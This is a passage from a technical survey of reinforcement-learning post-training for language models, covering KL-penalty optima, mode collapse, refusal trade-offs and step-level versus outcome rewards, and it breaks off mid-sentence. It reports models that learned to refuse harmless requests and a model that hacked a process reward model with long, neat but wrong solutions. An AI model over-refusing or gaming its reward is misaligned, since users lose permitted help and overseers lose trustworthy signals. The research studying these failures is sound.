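The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used in *DeepSeek-R1* and in Kim and Kumar's experiment, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds favoring the higher-reward response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, the factor is only 1.28. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with common settings, diversity is lost because the objective's optimum has low diversity, not because optimization fails.

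*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference model. This is only technically true, because a user will almost never see a response whose odds have fallen by a factor of 22,000.

The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, and real runs usually stop before reaching it. However, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles every reward gap. Replacing the reference model during training also weakens the penalty. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, $n$ such periods would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$.

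### How a small change in weights switches the answer

In the earlier example of a borderline question, refusing scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and complying scored 1.0 and 0.2. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, complying beats refusing by $1.7w - 0.8$. Suppose these are the only two responses and the reference model gives them equal probability. The optimal refusal rates are:

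| Weight on helpfulness | Refusals, $\beta = 0.001$ | Refusals, $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.465 | 99.99% | 55.9% |
| 0.470 | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| 0.475 | 0.06% | 45.3% |

With the smaller KL coefficient, a change of 0.01 in the weight turns a model that almost always refuses into one that almost always complies. The compromise that weighted sums miss scores about 0.05 lower than either refusing or complying, so the model almost never produces it. The weight at which the model switches between refusing and complying varies by prompt, so the average refusal rate over a dataset may change more gradually. But when a Lagrange multiplier drifts back and forth across that weight for a given prompt, such a small KL penalty does little to damp the swings.

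Small gaps in a safety score can also favour refusal. Suppose a moderation program gives a flat refusal a harm score of 0.001 and a safe, useful reply a score of 0.011. If the reward is 1 minus the harm score, the refusal earns 0.01 more. With $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy then strongly favours the refusal. Kim and colleagues avoided this in TARS by giving full reward to any answer with a harm score below 0.1. Both replies then earn the same reward, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model.

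### Why correct answers also lose variety

If every correct solution earns a reward of 1, the formula preserves the reference model's odds among them. But models trained this way still lose correct methods, partly because ordinary policy-gradient updates favour common responses. For example, a model might use one correct method 40% of the time, use another 10% of the time, and answer wrongly the remaining 50%. If a separate parameter controls each option's log-odds, the expected gradient for each option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.5. The gradient is 0.2 for the common method and 0.05 for the rare one, so the common method becomes more dominant even though both are correct.

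*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, so that answers gain no advantage from being common.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. With a small $\beta$, the best distribution it can represent is the one with the fewest errors, which often repeats a few safe answers.

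### Collapse in training experiments

*All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) sampled ten responses per problem from models that handle images and text, and found that the variety of their reasoning dropped sharply within the first 20 steps of GRPO.

Part of the loss comes from training on problems the model can already solve. If the model succeeds on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so more training on it can't raise that figure. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested this by restricting updates to problems with no observed success. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew as the success rate rose.

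Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more severe failure, in which accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems rose and then fell abruptly under GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties. They attribute this to the loss of distinct strategies. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, since their models with almost no entropy still solved most problems.

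Methods that protect entropy can also fail. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the algorithm limited the token updates that reduce entropy most, but accuracy on MATH500 still fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

These studies all reward only correct answers. With conflicting objectives, the clearest case of collapse is an early version of TARS. When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model also refused harmless requests. Pavlenko and colleagues' mathematics experiments show that a combined confidence reward can also lead a model to refuse.

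### Entropy bonuses and stronger penalties

An entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$, added to the KL penalty, changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{R(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Kim and Kumar set both coefficients to 0.001 for most tokens, which reduces the effect of a 0.01 gap from a factor of 22,000 to about 150. For answers to harmful prompts, they started with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, which reduces the factor to about 5. These figures are only a guide, because training programs compute entropy token by token. The entropy bonus also preserves bad answers along with good ones.

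Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its level before training. The method raises the bonus's coefficient while entropy is too low and lowers it otherwise. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept entropy near its original level and led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than training without a bonus. But the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from 0.63 on instruction following to −0.89 on coding, so no single level of entropy suits every task.

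Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 also prevented the fall in entropy. With a limit of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one update doesn't improve the objective any further, which makes it hard for rare but useful tokens to become more likely.

A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of small reward gaps, but it can't directly require a model to keep several methods. If the reference model uses four methods equally and the trained model uses only one, the divergence is $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is only 0.0014, so a tiny gain in reward can outweigh it and justify dropping three methods. With $\beta = 1$, a 1-point reward advantage for a correct answer over a wrong one multiplies its odds by only 2.7. *ARMOR* (2026) found this trade-off in experiments, where ordinary penalties let models discard valid reasoning and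 extreme ones suppressed all change.

Huang and colleagues instead balance the solution methods directly. A language model generates four methods for each problem, and the training program penalizes methods whose correct solutions gain probability faster than the others'. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 43.3% to 56.7%. Generating the methods without balancing them left accuracy at 43.3%, so the balancing seems to matter. A developer could do the same for different kinds of safe reply, but would first have to decide which kinds are worth keeping.

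### Mixing harmless and harmful prompts

Training on harmful prompts can cause a model to refuse harmless ones because the same parameters handle both. The KL formula doesn't predict this, since it gives each prompt its own optimum. Adding harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward penalizes the model for refusing them.

Kim and colleagues compared five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also increased refusals and shortened its reasoning. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Starting from a model lightly fine-tuned to give more varied responses also improved the trade-off.

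Training on a mix of tasks doesn't guarantee balance, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. During reinforcement learning, the model got better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones. A later stage of training reversed both changes. The uneven mix may partly explain the initial shift, but the report doesn't isolate its effect.

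### What step-level rewards do to diversity

If a model tries an unusual method and makes an arithmetic slip at the end, a step-level reward can penalize only the slip, which makes training less likely to eliminate the method.

The most relevant comparison comes from Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to analyse data by writing and running code (*Rewarding the Scientific Process*). With outcome rewards alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. When they added process rewards, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3 improved only with process rewards, which suggests that the extra entropy was useful. But the process reward model could run code to check each step, so it supplied new information as well as more frequent feedback. The experiment also had only one objective, so it did not test what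 happens when objectives compete.

The design of the step scores also matters, because a scorer that penalizes useful exploration would teach the agent to avoid it. Qiu and colleagues found that existing process reward models did penalize such exploration, for example when an agent guessed a column name, got an error and then looked up the right name. Their own model gives these steps an intermediate score.

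A step-level reward can also favour one style of reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the total number of pencils in three boxes of 12 red pencils and two boxes of 12 blue ones. The reference solution computes 36, 24 and 60. A shorter solution adds the boxes to get 5, then multiplies by 12. Both are correct, so an outcome reward would score them equally. If the reward is instead the share of steps that match the reference, the longer solution earns 1 and the shorter one 0.5. With $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy almost never uses the shorter method.

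Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a reward of this kind and the same KL coefficient. Their half-billion-parameter model solved 63.7% of school mathematics problems with this reward and 53.8% with an outcome reward. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its reasoning was logically valid with this reward, compared with 40% with the outcome reward, and its solutions were much longer. The researchers averaged the step scores into one reward per response and didn't measure diversity, so the experiment shows a change of style but doesn't establish whether the model lost methods.

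Checking whether each step is valid, instead of whether it matches a reference, would remove this bias. The pencil solutions would then tie if the program averaged the step scores, but the longer one would win 3 to 2 if the program added them.

Process rewards may also keep models from neglecting an objective. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on several kinds of logic problem with outcome rewards alone made models worse at inferring explanations from observations than before training. Giving 20% of the reward weight to matching the reasoning reversed the decline. By contrast, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many process rewards, including separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, and none provided a useful training signal on any of three model sizes.

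With segment-level rewards, the weight on the reasoning reward no longer affects which answer the model prefers after given reasoning. This removes the abrupt switching between objectives that apply to different segments, though each segment can still collapse separately. Kim and Kumar's cap on the reasoning reward may help, since all reasoning that scores above the cap gets the same reward. But their summed reward is also highest when unsafe reasoning precedes a safe answer, so the KL optimum doesn't explain why the model failed to learn both when trained on the sum.

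No controlled study has isolated the effect of step-level rewards on diversity when objectives conflict. Such a study could keep the scores, filter and KL coefficient fixed, change only which tokens receive each score, and count distinct good answers over several runs.

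## What theory says about step feedback and outcome feedback

The experiments so far do not show why scoring separate steps would help. A step score may contain information that a score for the whole response lacks, or it may contain the same information in a form that a training algorithm can use more easily. Which is true depends mainly on what the step score measures.

### Step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

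A bonus for good steps can change what a model learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016, slides) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because part of each lap took it towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

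$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. With $\gamma = 1$, moving away from the goal costs exactly what moving towards it earns, so riding in a circle earns nothing.

Suppose a response has three steps, which take the state from the prompt $s_0$ to the finished response $s_3$. The bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

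The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If every finished response has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every response to the prompt. For example, with $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2.

The bonuses therefore shift every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also stays the same, because it depends only on differences in reward between responses.

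Potential-based bonuses thus add no information about the goal. Whether they make the existing feedback easier to use depends on the algorithm. If GRPO adds up all the rewards and credits every token with the total, the bonuses contribute only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which subtracting the group's mean removes, so they have no effect. Under reward-to-go with $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses from a step onwards add up to minus the potential of the text before that step. The potential then acts as a baseline, which changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Own-reward credit can change the average too, unless the potential equals the model's true expected reward from each state.

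Normalization can also break the guarantee. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's mean step score from every step, then divides by the standard deviation. If the mean is −0.07, the subtraction adds 0.07 to each step, which gives a ten-step response 0.49 more than a three-step one.

Later work extended the idea to potentials that change over time, which still preserve the best policy according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). But one method for converting arbitrary rewards into potentials turned out to alter the best policy, and its critics proposed reducing the bonuses to zero by the end of training.

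### Whether outcomes contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two versions of the same dataset. With process supervision, the data include a reward $r_h$ for each of the $H$ steps in a response. With outcome supervision, they include only the total, $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$. In both versions, the rewards measure the same goal and the learner sees all the steps.

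The learner can try to recover the missing step rewards. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then uses that function's step rewards to run any algorithm that needs them.

The recovered rewards also have to be accurate for a new policy, which may behave differently from the policy that produced the data. Coverage measures how different they are:

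$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(h, s, a)}{P_{\text{data}}(h, s, a)}$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{data}}$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the data policy reach state $s$ at step $h$ and take action $a$ there. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. If the data policy chooses at random and the new policy always picks the first option, the new policy picks that option twice as often as the data policy at each step, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But the full sequence of ten first options is 1,024 times as likely under the new policy. Since outcome supervision scores full sequences, one might expect the amount of data it needs to depend on the larger number.

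The main theorem shows that the smaller number is enough. With $|\mathcal{D}|$ responses in the dataset, the error in the policy's estimated reward is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

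The proof must account for step-level errors that cancel in the total. If the recovered reward is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next, the total is still correct. But suppose two openings lead to the same state, and the recovered reward is 0.3 too high for one and 0.3 too low for the other. What happens next depends only on the state, so a later error of −0.3 would correct the first total but leave the second 0.6 too low. If the totals are accurate, the accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every common route into a state. Errors that still cancel have the form of potential-based bonuses, so they are harmless. States where this argument fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as they appear in the data.

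If a language model's state is the whole text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for full sequences. The theorem still holds, but the amount of data it requires can grow exponentially with length. A better guarantee would need to define states so that different wordings of the same partial solution count as equivalent.

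The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning usually generates new responses during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this online setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. If a single data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well, their guarantee for outcome feedback is worse than a standard guarantee for step feedback by only a factor of about $H$.

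Without good coverage, outcome feedback can require exponentially more attempts than step feedback, even for a task with two steps. The paper constructs such tasks with rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers. An agent with step feedback finds a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while an agent with outcome feedback needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$. Recovering the rewards first and exploring afterwards can also fail, because the agent may get stuck and never collect the data that would correct its mistakes.

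### Enough information does not make training stable

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. But developers have to use those algorithms, whose updates can be very noisy even when the dataset contains enough information to learn a good policy.

Suppose a response has 20 independent steps, each of which earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. One parameter controls the odds of success at one step, as in the earlier example with a reasoning score and an answer score. If the update uses that step's own reward minus its average, every response gives an update of 0.25. If it uses the total reward minus its average, the mean update is still 0.25, but the other 19 steps add noise with a standard deviation of 1.09. The average update over eight responses then has the wrong sign about 23% of the time.

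Fitting step rewards to thousands of totals would remove most of this noise, but GRPO doesn't do that. The theory also treats polynomial factors as minor, but $H^3$ is 8,000 for a response with 20 steps. Training can be steady with one kind of feedback and oscillate with the other, even when the two are nearly equivalent in theory.

### How the signal fades over long responses

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, February 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about outcome feedback. Emadi sorts partial solutions into a few kinds, such as on track and off track, and examines how long the effect of one step remains visible.

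Suppose a solution has a 10% chance of switching between on track and off track at each step. If its opening puts it on track, it has a 90% chance of being on track one step later. If its opening puts it off track, the chance is 10%. After 20 steps, the chances are 50.6% and 49.4%. The difference is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Emadi uses a measure based on squared differences, so it is multiplied by $\eta = 0.64$ at each step.

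Let $\Delta^2$ be the difference, on this squared measure, between a good and a bad version of step $t$ immediately after the step. To tell the two apart from final outcomes with a total error rate of $\varepsilon$, one needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. The critical horizon is the largest distance from the end at which a given $n$ could be enough. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 109 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the data adds only about seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

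Checking the solution every $k$ steps replaces the distance to the end with the distance to the next check, which is at most $k$. The table shows the minimum number of samples needed to judge the hardest step of a 100-step response, with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Steps between checks | $\eta = 0.9$ | $\eta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (outcome only) | 305,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 | 1,570 | 450 million |
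| 25 | 113 | 60,400 |
| 10 | 23 | 287 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |

A few checks help a lot, but checking every step adds little beyond checking every ten steps. Even spacing is best if the signal fades at a constant rate. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where it fades fastest. These bounds assume that a check reveals the state of the whole solution so far, so a score for only the latest sentence may not be enough.

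Emadi also argues that sampling more responses to the same prompt has limited value. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 responses provide only about as much information as five independent ones. This limit applies to conclusions across prompts, since responses to one prompt share its difficulty. It doesn't apply to estimating the success rate from a given text, because responses drawn independently from the same text are uncorrelated given that text.

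How step scores are combined also matters. A model that gets each of 100 steps right with 99% probability averages 99 correct steps, yet the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time. Training on the product of the step scores would target the correctness of the whole chain, but the gradient is tiny while the model still makes many mistakes. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting to the product.

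The formula is still hard to apply because Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$ from data to future work. The numerical tests of signal decay used synthetic chains built to satisfy the assumptions, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning.

### Why the two results are compatible

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | All the steps and the total reward | Final outcomes only |
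| Main assumption | The data cover the states that a new policy visits | Every step blurs earlier differences |
| Aim | A policy with nearly the highest reward | A judgment about one step |
| Data needed | Polynomial in the number of steps | Exponential in the distance to the end |

Emadi explains the fading signal by saying that the coverage coefficient grows exponentially in long processes. This is plausible when the state is the full text, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the signal also fades in the example with two kinds of state, where both are common and coverage is good.

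Training a nearly optimal model also doesn't require identifying the better opening, because choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate less when the opening's effect fades. In the example, after 20 steps, it takes about 20,000 outcomes to tell the two openings apart with a total error rate of 10%. But a model that always chose the worse one would lose only 1.2 percentage points of success.

A learner that observes the intermediate states can also work backwards. It can learn from outcomes that finishing on track is good, and from the steps which openings tend to keep a solution on track, so it never has to detect the opening's tiny effect on the final result. GRPO doesn't do this, so Emadi's bound describes GRPO better than Jia and colleagues' theorem does. PPO's second network can do it to some extent if it learns from its own later predictions.

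Both arguments assume that the outcome score measures everything the developer cares about. If an agent exposes private data at its third step but gives a perfect final answer, a score for the answer does not reflect the leak. Step feedback then provides information that outcome scores cannot, however many are collected.

### Step scores computed from outcomes

Many step scores add no new information because developers compute them from outcomes. VinePPO, for example, samples several continuations from the text before and after a step and uses the change in success rate as the step's advantage. That change is a potential-based reward whose potential is the success rate.

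Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by the change in success rate preserves the best policy, whichever fixed policy is used to measure that rate. Using the success rate itself as the reward can favour the wrong policy. In the example below, another model tries to complete the task from each point, and it succeeds 35% of the time from the start.

| Plan | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of rates | Sum of changes |
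|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

Plan B always succeeds, but only because of a second step that the other model seldom finds. Adding the rates favours plan A, since it looked promising for longer, while adding the changes favours plan B.

However, the changes provide no signal when every sampled continuation fails. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%, and the program samples 32 continuations before the step and 32 after it, all 64 fail about 99% of the time, and the estimated advantage is then zero even though the step helped.

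Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this on a search problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was given a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model initially failed every time, and neither outcome rewards nor VinePPO raised its success rate above zero, even though VinePPO ran for about five times as long. On a smaller graph, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, every method worked, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than outcome rewards did.

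The researchers also measured the changes with stronger models that could solve the large graph 65% or 85% of the time. With these models, about half of the steps or more had nonzero advantages, but the trained model still failed, often repeating characters until it ran out of space. The researchers think the stronger models were too different from the one in training. In principle, these rewards had the right optimum, so the failure shows that having the right optimum does not guarantee that training will succeed.

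Mixing in graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any step rewards. Easier graphs didn't always help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A program that checked each move against the graph could have given some feedback from the start, because its scores wouldn't depend on reaching the endpoint.

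### What carries over to several objectives

Potential-based rewards extend neatly to several objectives. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, gave each objective $c$ its own potential $\Phi_c$. By the same cancellation as before, every policy's expected reward on that objective becomes

$$V'_c = V_c - \Phi_c(s_0)$$

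This shifts every policy's return on a given objective by the same amount, so a policy that dominated another still does, and the same policies make up the Pareto front. The best policy under any fixed weighted sum also stays the same. If there is a constraint, the developer has to apply the limit to the original cost, because the bonuses shift the average cost.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a simulated submarine that had to trade travel time against the value of the treasure it found. It compared agents given a helpful potential, a deliberately misleading one and none. All three eventually found the ten best trade-offs, but the helpful potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it. In the longer paper, which also covers several agents learning together, Mannion and colleagues found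 that potentials could change which combinations of behavior the agents settled on.

Step rewards can also be recovered from totals when there are several objectives. If each objective has its own total, Jia and colleagues' theorem applies to each in turn, and the error in a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the errors. For rewards learned from preferences, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that the data may not determine the rewards uniquely, so a set of weights on the learned rewards can correspond to different weights on the true ones.

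Estimating step advantages from continuations is harder with several objectives, because the continuations must vary on each one. If one response in a thousand is dangerous, 64 continuations will all be safe about 94% of the time, and in those cases the step's estimated safety advantage is zero. The same continuations may vary a lot in helpfulness, so helpfulness alone determines the update.

None of these theorems shows that step feedback generally stabilizes training on conflicting objectives. Mannion and colleagues' result concerns which policies are optimal, not whether training reaches them smoothly. It also doesn't cover the segment-level rewards that Kim and Kumar used against over-refusal, because rewarding unsafe reasoning adds a new goal instead of guiding the model towards an existing one.

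A general theorem is impossible because a misleading potential slows learning and, in Nota and Thomas's example, own-reward credit led the agent to a far worse policy than it could have found. A useful theorem would need assumptions about how much each segment affects the other objectives, how accurate the baselines are, and how much updating one segment changes the others.

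## When step-level rewards help and what they cost

On tasks with one main objective, researchers can measure what step-level rewards add without a second objective interfering. These rewards have rescued stalled training, but they have also ruined training that was working. In the most careful comparison so far, their drawbacks outweighed their benefits.

### Choosing between finished solutions

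Much of the interest in step scores goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team collected 800,000 human labels marking steps in a model's mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. They trained a process reward model on these labels and a second reward model on final answers alone. For each test problem, a fixed language model wrote many solutions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

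The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical sets, and the model trained on step labels again did better. For a wrong solution, the labels stopped at the first mistake, so their main advantage was to show where the mistake was.

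Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are not evidence about stable training. Choosing among solutions with a reward model is also gentler than training on its scores. Picking the best of 100 solutions makes any given solution at most 100 times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty can multiply the odds between two responses by thousands for a tiny gap in reward. A few solutions that are scored too high therefore do limited harm when the reward model only chooses, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to write little else.

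### Learning when almost every attempt fails

The clearest successes for denser rewards come from tasks the model can hardly do at first. In August 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* described two such tasks. In one, a model had to produce an exact film quotation. The sparse reward gave credit only if the output contained the quotation, and deducted some for extra text. The dense reward also gave credit for near misses, based on how many single-character changes would turn the output into the quotation.

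The other task was a single competition problem, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a judge model checked for five milestones in the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. An answer of 117 still received 1, and 118 received 0.6.

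| Task and model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Equation, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Equation, Qwen2.5-7B trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dense reward helped a lot on the equation. It wasn't always necessary, since Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation with the sparse reward.

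In the last row, the researchers had first trained the model to avoid the correct solution. Its average score then rose to about 0.6 under the dense reward, although it never answered 117. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. That is possible, but the model could also have settled on the near miss 118, which earns exactly 0.6. To score higher, it would have had to sample the answer that the earlier training had suppressed.

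The paper concludes that dense rewards can teach a model behavior it almost never showed before, but every success in the table started from at least 0.3%, and the model that never produced the quotation in testing learned nothing from either reward. Each response got only one graded score, so the experiments show the value of a more informative score but not where to apply it. The milestones were also written for one problem, by people who knew the solution.

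### Hacking a process reward model

For most tasks nobody can write such milestones, so developers use a learned process reward model, which makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that one widely used model separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on an easier mathematics benchmark but much less well on harder ones, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. Multiplying the step scores to get a score for the whole solution can make this worse. If ten steps each score 0.95, their product is 0.60, but wrongly scoring one of them at 0.3 lowers it to 0.19.

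The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the product of the step scores as its only reward. The scores rose quickly, while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. On school math problems, the trained model got 31.2% right, compared with 71.1% for a model trained on correct answers. Its solutions were long and neatly divided into numbered steps, but they contained basic reasoning errors.

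A second process reward model, not used in training, revealed the reward hacking. On a set of hard prompts, the hacked model averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in training but only 0.03 on the second one. A model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered correctly at about the same rate, under 2%, so final answers alone would not have distinguished them on these prompts.

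However, hacking depended on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step scores alone got 61.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, barely below the 61.7% from training on correct answers.

### Tying step scores to the verified answer

When a program can check the final answer, developers can use that check to limit the damage from bad step scores. Three recent methods do this in different ways. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem, two of them correct, and a process reward model gives each solution an average step score. The table shows the solutions' advantages under ordinary GRPO, under GRPO with the step scores simply added, and under two of the three methods.

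| Final answer | Step score | GRPO | Step score added | Step score centered if wrong | Consistency filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Keeps |
| Correct | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Drops |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.75 | Drops |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −1 | −0.7 | −1.25 | Keeps |

Adding the scores directly almost cancels the penalty on the third solution, which is wrong but reads well. The consistency filter avoids this by using step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. *Beyond Correctness*, by Ye, Yu and colleagues, keeps correct solutions with high step scores and wrong ones with low step scores, and balances the numbers of each. It reports accuracy more than 4% higher than blending the two rewards. But a filter can't provide a training signal when every answer is wrong, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero whichever solutions remain.

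Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use the centered version in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They take the average step score of the wrong solutions to a prompt, 0.55 in the example, and subtract it from each wrong solution's score. A well-written wrong solution can still score higher than a badly written one, but wrong solutions as a group get no bonus. When all the answers are wrong, the centered scores still give the model something to learn from.

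On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards with the same number of responses per prompt. Without the centering, accuracy was 67.8%, so uncorrected step scores didn't help on this test. On AMC 2023, uncorrected step scores raised accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0%, and centering raised it to 59.0%. Not all the gains carried over to a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 57.0% on AMC with the full method, while one of the outcome-only models scored 66.0%.

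The researchers argue that centering reduces noise without changing the average update. This isn't right, because which solutions are wrong depends on the model. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, then

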